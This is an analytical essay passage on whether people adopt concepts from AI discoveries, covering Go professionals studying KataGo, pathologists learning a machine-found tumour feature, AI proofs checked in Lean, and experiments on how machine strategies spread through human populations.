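Vazquez Nuñez replies that these tests treat Go as if players memorised the whole board, as chess players do. In the opening, stones in one corner often have little effect on those in another, so players memorise each corner separately. By move 7, one of her own practice games no longer matched any game in a database of 80,000. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

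A player who knows 20 sequences for each of the four corners can combine them in 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 ways, even before counting the different orders in which the players might complete them. Most of those combinations will be new to any database, although every part is familiar. The 600,000 added engine moves would make up only 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, far too few to cover the combinations.

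Replies to an unexpected move may come from memory as well. Vazquez Nuñez points out that an early position often has more than ten moves that engines rate almost equally, and that experts know many of them. An opponent who plays the engine's fourth choice has left the engine's top line, but may still be playing a joseki both players know. This also weakens the test that removed exact matches with KataGo, because players could have memorised its second and third choices too.

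So the tests rule out memorisation of whole games, but not of local sequences such as joseki. A better test would search the database one corner at a time and grade only the moves that matched no known local pattern. If those moves had improved after 2016, memorised joseki could not explain the improvement.

Her conclusion that players haven't improved after the opening is less secure, partly because of a flaw she identifies in the decision quality score. On an empty board, her computer estimates White's chance of winning at 60% with a komi of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5, so one point is worth 16 percentage points when the game is even. But a player whose chance has already fallen to 10% can't lose more than another 10 percentage points, however bad the mistake.

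Vazquez Nuñez uses this to explain why decision quality exaggerates the importance of opening mistakes. The same effect could also hide improvement later in the game. If professionals now leave the opening in more even positions, each later mistake will lower their win rate more than it would have in a lopsided game. They could be losing fewer points of territory after move 60 and still have the same decision quality. KataGo also estimates the score in points, which would be a better way to compare the later stages of games from before and after 2016.

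Choosing a joseki, a standard sequence of moves, can also take understanding. In an interview with Lantz (2026, *go lives*), the American Go teacher Nate Morse says that engines taught players to break off a joseki whenever something elsewhere on the board matters more. He thinks professionals now rely somewhat less on long memorised sequences and more on general principles for the opening. That would be a change in concepts, because players can apply a principle to a position they have never seen. But Morse says he doesn't know in detail how top professionals study, so this is an informed impression.

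### Studying with KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studies with KataGo every morning. The program marks its preferred move with a blue spot, and he rearranges the stones to try to work out why it chose that move. Michelle Kim described his routine in MIT Technology Review in February 2026 (reproduced in Fanatical Futurist, 2026). Kim also reports that professionals can hardly compete now without AI, and that other players call Shin "Shintelligence" because his moves resemble an engine's.

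Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo matches AI's choices over 37% of the time. The blog Live in the Future gives 37.5%, against a professional average of 28.5%, and credits the figures to the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go). This rather obscure blog is the only source for the average. The average also shouldn't be compared with the 40% that Shin and colleagues found, because their figure covers only the first 60 moves, where matching an engine is easiest. Shin Jin-seo may match KataGo more often than other professionals because he has learned more from it, or because stronger players find good moves more often.

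Digital Watch describes professionals copying AI's suggestions instead of developing their own styles, which tends to make their openings alike. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, since players can combine the same KataGo corner sequences in new ways. Laight's (2026) forum post *Article - AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* quotes a passage from Kim's article in which Lee Sedol says that he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. According to the same passage, even Shin Jin-seo doesn't understand all of AI's moves.

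Players once needed strong opponents and teachers, who were concentrated in East Asia's elite Go schools, but now anyone can train with KataGo at home. Kim's article credits this wider access with helping more women rise in the rankings. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. This kind of improvement can show up in games between people because women who had lacked good training partners stood to gain more than rivals who already had them. But determining how much of the rise is due to AI would require a comparison with other changes in women's Go.

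What people learn seems to depend on how they use the engine. Morse, for instance, starts with a theory, perhaps that a certain exchange of moves will gain him half a point. He enters the moves, sees that KataGo scores them as a three-point loss, and tries to work out why. He warns against looking at the engine's answer first, because the player then has no prediction to correct. He also finds that weaker players have become far too confident that a move is right once KataGo's analysis supports it.

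People can also be wrong about whether they are learning. An acquaintance of Vazquez Nuñez who had reached the top rank on a Go server told her at length how studying with AI had made him so strong. When she looked through his games, she found he had used an engine in every one. She thinks many cheats believe they are still choosing their own moves, although they almost always play the engine's first suggestion. She says she has to resist the temptation to stop thinking when she studies with AI.

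### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first and won the other two, as the South Korean daily 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun) reported in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). His results provide an outside check that the grading studies lack, because the rules of Go decided who won, regardless of how closely his moves resembled KataGo's.

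Shin Jin-seo received a handicap in the match, which the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) leaves out. He started each game with two black stones on the board before White moved, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. Morse estimates that the handicap was worth about 18 points. KataGo put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start of the final game, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha).

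That 99% assumes both sides play at KataGo's level. People do much worse in practice. Morse says FineArt, another strong engine, wins around 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game has a less than 3% chance of winning at least two out of three. Many people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a good result for Shin Jin-seo.

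But the playing conditions favoured him more than those casual games would have. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse also thinks the organisers left off a setting that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. The wins are still impressive, but the 3% figure overstates how unlikely they were.

KataGo's third move in the first game was very unusual. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo thought it was playing to exploit him, and he became too defensive. He later overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost. He had studied KataGo for years, but that had not prepared him to interpret a move it rarely plays.

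For the second game, Shin Jin-seo prepared an opening called the flying dagger, a long joseki that fills much of a corner. 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), explains that he wanted to shrink the area in which KataGo could catch up. The joseki is so complicated that professionals still make mistakes in it, but Morse says he played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. Shin Jin-seo said afterwards that his plan for the opening had worked.

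Playing the sequence correctly doesn't show that he understood each move in it. A better test would have been whether he could answer a surprising move from KataGo in the middle of the joseki without preparation. But he did understand what the sequence was good for. He chose KataGo's moves based on his own view of the match, because he had a lead to protect and the opening would use up space and leave fewer chances for things to go wrong.

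Shin Jin-seo could not have memorised what came next. KataGo counterattacked in the middle of the game, and he thought for a while that he was losing, but he survived the fight and won by 4.5 points. This took great skill, though he did not necessarily learn it from AI. Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that the engine is better at judging the resulting positions. Winning a fight by calculation is therefore weak evidence that Shin had adopted KataGo's judgement.

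The final game is better evidence of judgement. Shin Jin-seo avoided large fights, attacked at move 80 and turned the area he gained into territory. He won by 11.5 points, so he lost only about 7 points of his initial lead over roughly 110 moves of his own. Morse thinks he gave up some of those points deliberately, to simplify the position. To do that safely, a player has to know roughly how far ahead he is and how many points each simplification loses. Most of this happened after move 60, the part of the game in which Vazquez Nuñez doubts that professionals have improved.

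It doesn't refute her, since she is talking about professionals in general and accepts that some individuals have learned a lot from AI. The match also has no baseline, because no champion from before 2016 played this version of KataGo with two stones, so nobody knows how many points Lee Sedol in his prime would have given up. Shin Jin-seo has said that he became world number one around 2020, about when KataGo became much stronger. But his rivals could download the same program, so if it helped him overtake them, he must have used it better than they did.

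### When the engine is wrong

Players who treat KataGo as the standard may also learn its mistakes. *Champion Model Is No Go* reports that researchers at MIT, UC Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The program beat KataGo by leading it to treat a game as won and end it too early, although a middling human player could beat the program. An engine can therefore defeat every champion and still badly misjudge positions that rarely come up in normal play.

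The same line of research later found a weakness that people could use themselves. KataGo misjudged whether some groups of stones would survive when one group surrounded another, and amateurs could learn to create these positions. Morse says this played no part in Shin Jin-seo's wins. KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, and the best-known versions of the trick no longer work. Morse expects that many other weaknesses remain, but that most will be harder for people to recognise.

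Games between people may not reveal these errors. If both players have learned from KataGo that a position is safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the result will seem to confirm the engine's evaluation. Developers can fix the errors in a newer version of KataGo, but players who studied the old one may keep its mistakes until they check those positions again.

Shin Jin-seo sometimes disagrees with KataGo. In commentaries on his world championship games, he has pointed out KataGo recommendations that he considers errors and given the moves he believes are correct. If he is right, playing the correct move would lower his decision quality score.

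## Doctors and mathematicians learning from machine findings

Medicine and mathematics also have outside checks, since doctors can see whether patients survive and mathematicians can check a proof for gaps. Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, have learned to recognise at least one pattern that a machine picked out, and their own scores for it predicted patients' survival. Mathematicians have accepted major results from AI systems, but there is little evidence so far that they have adopted the ideas in the proofs.

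### A pattern in tumour tissue

Surgeons can usually remove a colorectal tumour that has not spread to distant organs, but some of these patients later die of the cancer. Doctors want to know who is at high risk, because chemotherapy helps only some patients and can do serious harm. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) built a neural network that predicts which patients will die of the disease. They used 27,300 tissue slides from 3,652 cases and the patients' survival records, and did not specify which tissue features the network should use.

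On 1,239 new cases, the network had an AUC of 0.70. This means that if one patient who died of the cancer within five years and one who did not are picked at random, the network gives the first a higher risk score about 70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Facts doctors already record, such as the patient's age and how deep the tumour has grown, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores, so it was apparently responding to something else in the tissue.

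To find out what, the researchers cut the slides into square patches and ran them through a second network, which other researchers had trained to tell similar photographs from dissimilar ones. This network turned each patch into a list of numbers, and patches that looked alike got similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorted 100,000 patches of tumour tissue into 200 groups. For each patient, the researchers calculated the percentage of tumour patches in each group. Together, these percentages explained 73% of the variation in the survival network's score.

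Patches in group 72 had an average risk score of 2.76, while no other group averaged more than 0.97. Tumour cells inside blood or lymph vessels, the most dangerous-looking feature that pathologists had marked by hand, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who reviewed typical patches from group 72 saw small clumps of quite abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The researchers named the pattern the tumour adipose feature, after the medical term for fat tissue.

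The second network and the clustering algorithm defined this feature by visual similarity, and the survival network's scores only showed which group was worth examining. The feature is therefore not exactly the survival network's own concept.

### Agreeing with the algorithm and predicting survival

Wulczyn and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the feature from examples. Two pathologists and three other researchers studied 50 patches from group 72, half of them the most typical and half chosen at random. They classified 50 practice patches and saw the algorithm's answers, then classified 200 new patches, 100 of them from the group. The pathologists got 87% and 90.5% right, and the other three got between 90% and 95.5%.

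All five co-authored the study, so they may have known the material better than an ordinary doctor. The larger limitation is that answers were marked right if they matched the algorithm's. The scores show that people had learned the machine's category and could apply it to new patches, but the scores could have been just as high if the category had nothing to do with survival.

The amount of the feature in each tumour, as measured by software, predicted survival with an AUC of 0.66 in the first set of new cases and 0.68 in a second, later set, where the full network scored 0.69. It was still unclear whether the feature would also predict survival when pathologists judged it, since they disagreed with the algorithm on about one patch in ten and normally look at whole slides.

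In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied the earlier examples and practised on other cases. They then examined the patients' slides through ordinary microscopes, without knowing who had survived, and scored the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether it was widespread. Two people who each labelled a random quarter of the cases widespread would have agreed on about 63%.

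Within eight years, 40 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died, compared with 81 of the other 195. After adjusting for cancer stage, L'Imperio and colleagues estimated that patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). No algorithm took part in the scoring, so this is evidence that the pathologists had learned something useful for predicting survival, as well as how to match the machine's output.

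The survival records also helped to show where to set the cut-off for a positive result. Patients with the feature in only one place or in several did about as well as patients without it. The researchers had planned to count "several places" as positive, but with that cut-off the feature did not significantly predict deaths from the cancer itself. A pathologist could have agreed with the algorithm about every patch and still have chosen the planned cut-off.

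### What some pathologists had already seen

A group of pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had independently noticed something similar by eye. They count a tumour as positive if a tumour gland, or at least five tumour cells, touches fat cells at the tumour's edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reports direct contact in 117 of 175 published patches of the machine's feature, including all 25 of the most typical. In many of the others, a thin layer of tissue separated the tumour from the fat. A few had no cancer next to the fat, only inflammation or nerve tissue that resembled cancer.

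The same researchers examined 138 tumours without direct contact. The machine's feature was present in 45, and those patients did not do significantly worse than the other 93. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but it suggests that direct contact causes most of the difference in survival. If so, the machine's category is too wide, and a pathologist who copied it exactly would label some patients as high-risk without good reason.

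Later research has focused on the human definition, which is simpler to apply. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results from 5,932 patients and found that those with direct contact died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others. They also describe a Finnish study that compared direct contact with tumour budding, an established warning sign in which small clusters of cells break away from the tumour. Once the researchers adjusted for direct contact and other factors, budding no longer predicted cancer deaths, but direct contact still did.

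*Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a comparison of 196 patients, a different survival network also gave higher risk scores to tumours with either version of the feature. The original machine finding was new to most pathologists, but a few already had the idea, and the finding's main effect may have been to strengthen the case for it.

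Neither version seems to have become part of routine care. Under the World Health Organization's classification, pathology reports should include three features of the tissue, and contact with fat is not one of them, according to *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (Foersch, Harb and colleagues, 2025). Every study in the 2026 meta-analysis by Reitsam and colleagues used old cases, and the team calls for studies that follow new patients. Better prediction also doesn't help anyone live longer unless it leads to better treatment. In a Dutch study, chemotherapy seemed to help patients whose tumors had direct contact with fat more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant when tested directly.

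### What a check in Lean establishes

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) says that the mathematician David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Under this rule, if the list contains A and "A implies B", the next line may be B. Applying the rule takes no insight, so a computer can check it. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

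In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that a successful check establishes the theorem exactly as the code states it. Somebody still has to confirm that this is the theorem people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a translation that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 papers, the code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

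The check also covers only the code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and finds that the two arguments do not match. Lean can still establish a theorem in such a case, but a mathematician who studies the written proof may be learning an argument that Lean never checked.

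Even a perfect match between the two would not show that anyone had understood the proof. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. An algebraic proof adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² to get (n + 1)². A visual proof arranges nine dots in a three-by-three square, then adds seven more along two sides and the corner to make a four-by-four square. Lean would accept a formal version of either, but a person who has seen the dots knows why odd numbers produce squares and may think of using dots for other sums. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) similarly distinguishes establishing that a theorem is true from helping people understand why.

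### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The difference would be extreme for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which control how the prime numbers are spread out. If it is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For x equal to a million, the formula gives about 130 more than the actual count of 78,498, an error well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

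In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's language model, Claude. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of millions of lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said that they had full confidence in the proof. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was 60,000. He said he couldn't have produced a readable version, and guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary.

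Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis as an established fact, and theorems that assumed it now hold unconditionally. But nobody can learn much about why it is true from 60,000 pages that their author considers mostly unnecessary. So far, people have adopted the result without the concepts that led to it, as Go players can memorise an engine's moves without understanding them.

### Whether mathematicians have taken up the ideas

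In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Studying them is difficult. In October 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on one reader's impression that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. That reader expected people to write enlightening versions eventually. theHigherGeometer also said that someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of the paper on the unique games conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science, and got one. Some of the difficulty may come from bad writing, which AI can help to fix. In his slides,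 *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls comprehension the real bottleneck in mathematics and expects AI to help by explaining formal proofs in ordinary language.

The best example of extracting ideas from an AI proof comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. In 2026 he reworked a machine proof of about 90,000 lines of Lean into a version of about 15,000. By his own account, this took several days and a lot of help from AI. He simplified the argument, connected it to earlier research and brought out the main ideas. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu calls this stage digestion, to distinguish it from finding and verifying a proof, and quotes Tao's description of it as "subjective and human-paced".

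Tao's work shows that people can get ideas out of a machine's proof, but not that mathematicians have adopted those ideas, which would mean using them on new problems. Letovsky's earlier research, together with his *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), suggests a way to study this, though he doesn't apply it to adoption himself. For his doctoral thesis in the 1980s, he recorded what programmers said aloud while they modified software, to find out what it means to understand a program. Researchers could ask mathematicians who have read an AI proof to adapt it, without using AI, to a slightly different theorem. If they succeeded more often than mathematicians who had read only the theorem, they would have learned something from the proof.

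No published study seems to have tried this, and the accounts from 2026 are mostly about checking, reading and rewriting. OpenAI's 722 papers came out only in October 2026, so the lack of evidence by December is a poor guide to what mathematicians will eventually learn. In chess, Magnus Carlsen credited AlphaZero with changing his style about a year and a half after DeepMind published the program's first games.

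Mathematicians may learn less from machine findings than they could, because they earn credit mainly for proving theorems first. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls announcing a theorem on a conference slide without ever writing up the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it, but now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so. An unreadable proof of a famous theorem could have the same effect. Some mathematicians may still be willing to do the work, since they ultimately want understanding as well as true statements, as Avigad argues in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026).

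### Survival records and formal proofs as checks

Survival records take years to collect and are noisy. The patients in Monza had their cancers between 2013 and 2015, and the researchers followed them until the end of 2021. Only 36 had died of the cancer by then, so the estimate of how much the widespread feature multiplied that risk ranged from 1.09 to 4.70. Differences in treatment can also distort the comparison. If doctors start giving more chemotherapy to patients with the feature, and it works, those patients will live longer and the feature will seem less predictive.

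But researchers can use survival records to test the concept itself. If pathologists sort patients into groups that have nothing to do with the disease, the groups should survive at about the same rate. Researchers can also use the records to compare versions of a concept, such as widespread versus occasional, or touching fat versus only being near it.

Lean can check a proof of ordinary size in minutes and leaves very little doubt that the theorem is true. But it can't compare concepts this way, because it accepts a roundabout proof as readily as a short one, and a clumsy definition as readily as one that makes other problems easier. Mathematicians find out which definitions and ideas are useful by trying them on other problems. That can take longer than a survival study, and it can't begin until someone understands the proof well enough to try them.

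## An experiment on whether a machine's strategy outlives the machine

Nobody can replay the history of chess or Go without engines, so it is hard to know how much professionals' play would have changed anyway. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) compared groups with and without machines on a small scale in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They set up 30 populations of paid online participants and put machine players into the first generation of half of them. The later generations were entirely human, so the researchers could see whether people still used the strategies the machines had found.

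### A task in which caution costs points

Each player makes ten moves through a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Every link is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and the player tries to collect as many points as possible. Players see only the links leading out of the nodes they have reached, so they can't plan the whole route in advance.

The network has four hidden levels. At the bottom, players can collect 200 points a move. Links worth 400 points exist only at the top, and every route there includes at least three losses of 50. A cautious player who gains 200 points ten times ends with 2,000. A player who accepts three losses and then gains 400 points seven times ends with 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

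| Points after | Cautious player | Player who accepts early losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 600 | −150 |
| 5 moves | 1,000 | 650 |
| 6 moves | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 moves | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 moves | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The second player is behind until the seventh move. Someone who takes one or two losses and then gives up has only lost points, and will probably conclude that it was right to be cautious.

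People avoided losses so consistently that they would have explored better by clicking at random. In the attempts they made before copying anyone, they reached the top level 192 times, while random moves would have reached it about 924 times. Practice didn't help, since first-generation players became more cautious over their six attempts.

The machine players learned by trying moves and gradually favouring those that led to more points. They also saw only the next links and settled on the cautious strategy at first. But they played 20,000 practice rounds in about five minutes, and eventually found the better strategy.

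Each population had five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the first-generation players were machines, and the other 15 populations were entirely human. Altogether, 1,155 people took part.

From the second generation on, players first tried two networks alone. They then saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which. On four networks, they watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same network themselves. Finally, they played four new networks alone, where a memorised route would have been useless, and the next generation could learn from recordings of those games.

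### Which populations kept the strategy

In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the second generation learned the strategy of accepting early losses. In nine of them, at least one person in every later generation used it, and in the other six it had died out by the last generation. In 14 of the 15 human-only populations, nobody found the strategy. In the other, one player discovered it in the fourth generation and four players in the fifth learned it.

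About 87% of learners chose to learn from the highest scorer they were shown, and 90% of those in the second generation of the mixed populations chose a machine. By the last generation, a chain of teachers linked every player in those populations to a machine. This was true even in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so the chains show whose games people watched but not what they learned.

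The figure of nine out of 15 also rests on a generous definition. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one player in eight was enough. Average scores suggest that the benefit faded. In the second generation, people in mixed populations scored about 405 points more than people in human-only ones. By the fifth, the lead was 229 points, partly because the human-only populations had improved. At that rate, the lead would disappear after about four more generations, but it might instead level off, and five generations are too few to tell.

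Still, this is stronger evidence than the chess study with four grandmasters could provide. The experiment had a control group, and players earned points whether or not their moves matched a machine's. The machines had finished training before anyone copied them, so any convergence came from changes in the people. The researchers' statistical model implies that people in the second generation of the mixed populations chose the machines' preferred move about 80% of the time, compared with about 57% in the human-only populations.

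### What the players wrote

Scores can rise without anyone learning a concept. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex asked chains of people to set four sliders and paid them according to the result. In one version, the researchers assigned the payoffs to slider positions at random, so there was nothing to understand. Payoffs still rose over the generations, because people could keep the best settings they inherited and occasionally find better ones by chance.

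The new networks in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment already rule out copying of that kind, and the players' own descriptions are further evidence against it. All participants wrote down their strategy twice, and three annotators, who didn't know which kind of population a description came from, marked whether it mentioned deliberately accepting losses. In the later generations of the mixed populations, 2.7% of players mentioned this before they had watched anyone and 39.8% did so afterwards (between about 30% and 50% in each generation). In the human-only populations, the share went from 1.7% to 1.9%.

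One player who had learned the strategy wrote, "Take a loss for the first three moves." A cautious player wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

The researchers never showed these descriptions to the next generation, so a fifth-generation player who could state the strategy must have worked it out from watching and playing. Such players had learned that they had to accept an early loss to get something better, and they could apply that judgement to a network they had never seen. This is evidence that they had acquired a concept as well as copied behaviour.

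Some caution is warranted about the descriptions too. Seven of the 120 first-generation players in the human-only populations also seemed to mention the strategy, mostly in vague remarks about giving up points to gain some, but they scored poorly. The rule people learned may also be shallower than it sounds, because the researchers had simplified the task so that players could do well by taking a loss whenever one was available, without knowing why that works.

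*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without understanding can succeed while the situation stays the same, but that people often need to know the reason for a technique to adapt it. A network where early losses bring no later gains would be a good test of whether players understood the strategy. In a pilot, some participants were confused by networks in which accepting losses was no better than caution. The researchers then removed the networks where accepting losses did worse than caution, about 9% of the total, so the final experiment can't show whether players knew when to abandon the strategy.

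### Three conditions for lasting adoption

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's strategy can permanently change how people solve problems if it is hard for people to discover, easy for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do.

The researchers ran ten rounds of pilots to find a task that met all three conditions. In the first round, people couldn't repeat the strategy even after seeing it. In the second, the researchers also explained it in writing, but still only four out of ten people could reproduce it. A later version was so simple that some people found the strategy on their own. The final experiment therefore shows that lasting adoption can happen under these conditions, but not how often real discoveries meet them.

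The researchers used a simulation to study what happens when a condition fails. It had 20 generations of 20 simulated players, with five machines in the first generation. Each player makes K attempts, and a fraction q of them are attempts at the better strategy. If each of those succeeds with probability d, the player's chance of discovering it is:

1 − (1 − q × d)ᴷ

Each simulated person makes ten attempts and tries the better strategy 1% of the time. If d is one in a thousand, a person has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, and 400 people have about a 4% chance between them. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts and tries both strategies equally often has a 39% chance, and five such machines have a 92% chance between them. But if d is one half, 20 people have a 63% chance of finding the strategy in one generation without help, so the machines add little.

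When the strategy was hard to pass on, it died out in the simulation after the machines were gone. Copying errors build up over the generations unless learners are good at choosing whom to copy. Suppose that half of a generation has the strategy and that copying works nine times out of ten. If learners choose a teacher at random, 45% of the next generation will have it, then 41%, and the share will keep falling. If each learner instead sees five candidates and chooses one who has the strategy whenever possible, about 97% will find such a teacher and about 87% will learn the strategy.

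Learners can choose this way only if they can see which strategy is better. In the simulation, the better strategy failed to spread or last when learners paid too little attention to scores, or when the scores were very noisy. These problems mattered less when machines were present in every generation, presumably because people could learn the strategy from them again. Most people who use AI today are in that position, so a strategy could remain common among them even if they were poor at teaching it to each other.

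An experiment without any machines supports the third condition. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022), 3,450 people were asked to put six pictures into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. One common method always uses the same 15 comparisons and is easy to teach. Another uses the earlier results to choose the next comparison and sometimes needs only five, but it is harder to describe and learn. The more efficient method came to dominate eight of ten populations when people could see how well their potential teachers had done, but the easier method dominated nine of ten when they couldn't.

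In an earlier experiment, the machine's strategy was hard to pass on. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) used a similar network task, but arranged the players in chains of eight where each saw only the previous player's solution. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm that was more willing than people to accept large losses. The next person scored higher as a result, but the gain disappeared within about two generations. People copied fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from equally good human ones, although they didn't know which were which. They also copied less from human solutions that involved large losses, so they seem to have disliked the strategy rather than its source.

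In the 2026 experiment, people could choose whom to copy, and the strategy was a simple rule. Either change could explain why the strategy lasted longer, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which one did.

### Why AlphaFold is different

Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo, which changed how professionals play Go, with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold predicts them far better than people can, but the researchers say its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. They classify it as a discovery people can neither learn nor preserve, so it would fail the second condition.

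That may be right, but they don't report any attempt to teach people what AlphaFold has learned. Another possible explanation is that biologists have little reason to learn it. Someone who needs the shape of another protein can run the program again, whereas a Go professional has to play without an engine. Thomas Eisenmann, one of the study's lead authors, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries can help people develop new skills if people can understand the discoveries. People may also need a reason to do the task themselves.

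### If the scores were misleading

Learners in the 2026 experiment saw correct scores that measured what players were trying to achieve, so copying the top scorer was a good way to find the better strategy. The study shows how good strategies spread when people can see which ones are good. If the scores were wrong, the same copying could spread bad strategies.

If learners had seen only the points earned in the first six moves, the cautious player would have seemed to be ahead, 1,200 to 1,050. Learners who always copied the top scorer would have chosen caution, and the better strategy would probably have died out almost at once. The simulation covers random noise in the scores, but not this kind of consistent error. Noise tends to average out over many games, but a score that leaves out the last four moves stays misleading however many games people watch.

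Some evidence suggests that people copy success even when it is a poor guide. *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* looked at risky choices, where the most successful person may have taken large risks and been lucky. In an experiment with 96 participants, people imitated a successful example, took more risks and did worse. *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging* (2025) found that people searching for randomly placed rewards were still somewhat drawn to successful players, though much less than when success was informative.

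So people do adjust, at least partly. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (2020), participants in a quiz could see how often others had been copied, and they relied on this when it was a good sign of success. It was a good sign only because earlier copiers had seen reliable information about who was doing well. If nobody has such information, popularity isn't a reliable guide to success, and people could pass on a machine's errors as readily as its discoveries. Often people have no score to follow, even a misleading one, as when someone picks up a word that a chatbot uses often.

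## Words and descriptions taken from language models

In the network experiment, players earned points for finding a good route, whether or not anyone else took it. In the 40-round description game that Chen and colleagues ran, all 24 players in a group described the same tangram, an abstract figure of flat geometric pieces. Their pay in each round depended only on how similar their sentence was to their partner's, so the game can show whose way of describing the figure spread, but not whether it was a good one.

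The groups contained 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 copies of a language model (0, 12.5, 33.3, 50 or 75% of the players). The researchers recruited the human players at Chinese universities and told them that any partner might be an AI.

### Agreement on the AI's terms

The researchers compared the lists of numbers that represent two sentences' meanings, a and b, with a standard formula:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

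The first part, a · b, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the sizes of the lists, ‖a‖ and ‖b‖, makes the similarity depend only on their directions. So (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. A group's agreement is the average similarity of all 276 pairs of players in the final round.

The same formula shows how far each player moved toward the other side's first-round average, if distance is 1 minus the similarity:

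movement = distance in round 1 − distance in round 40

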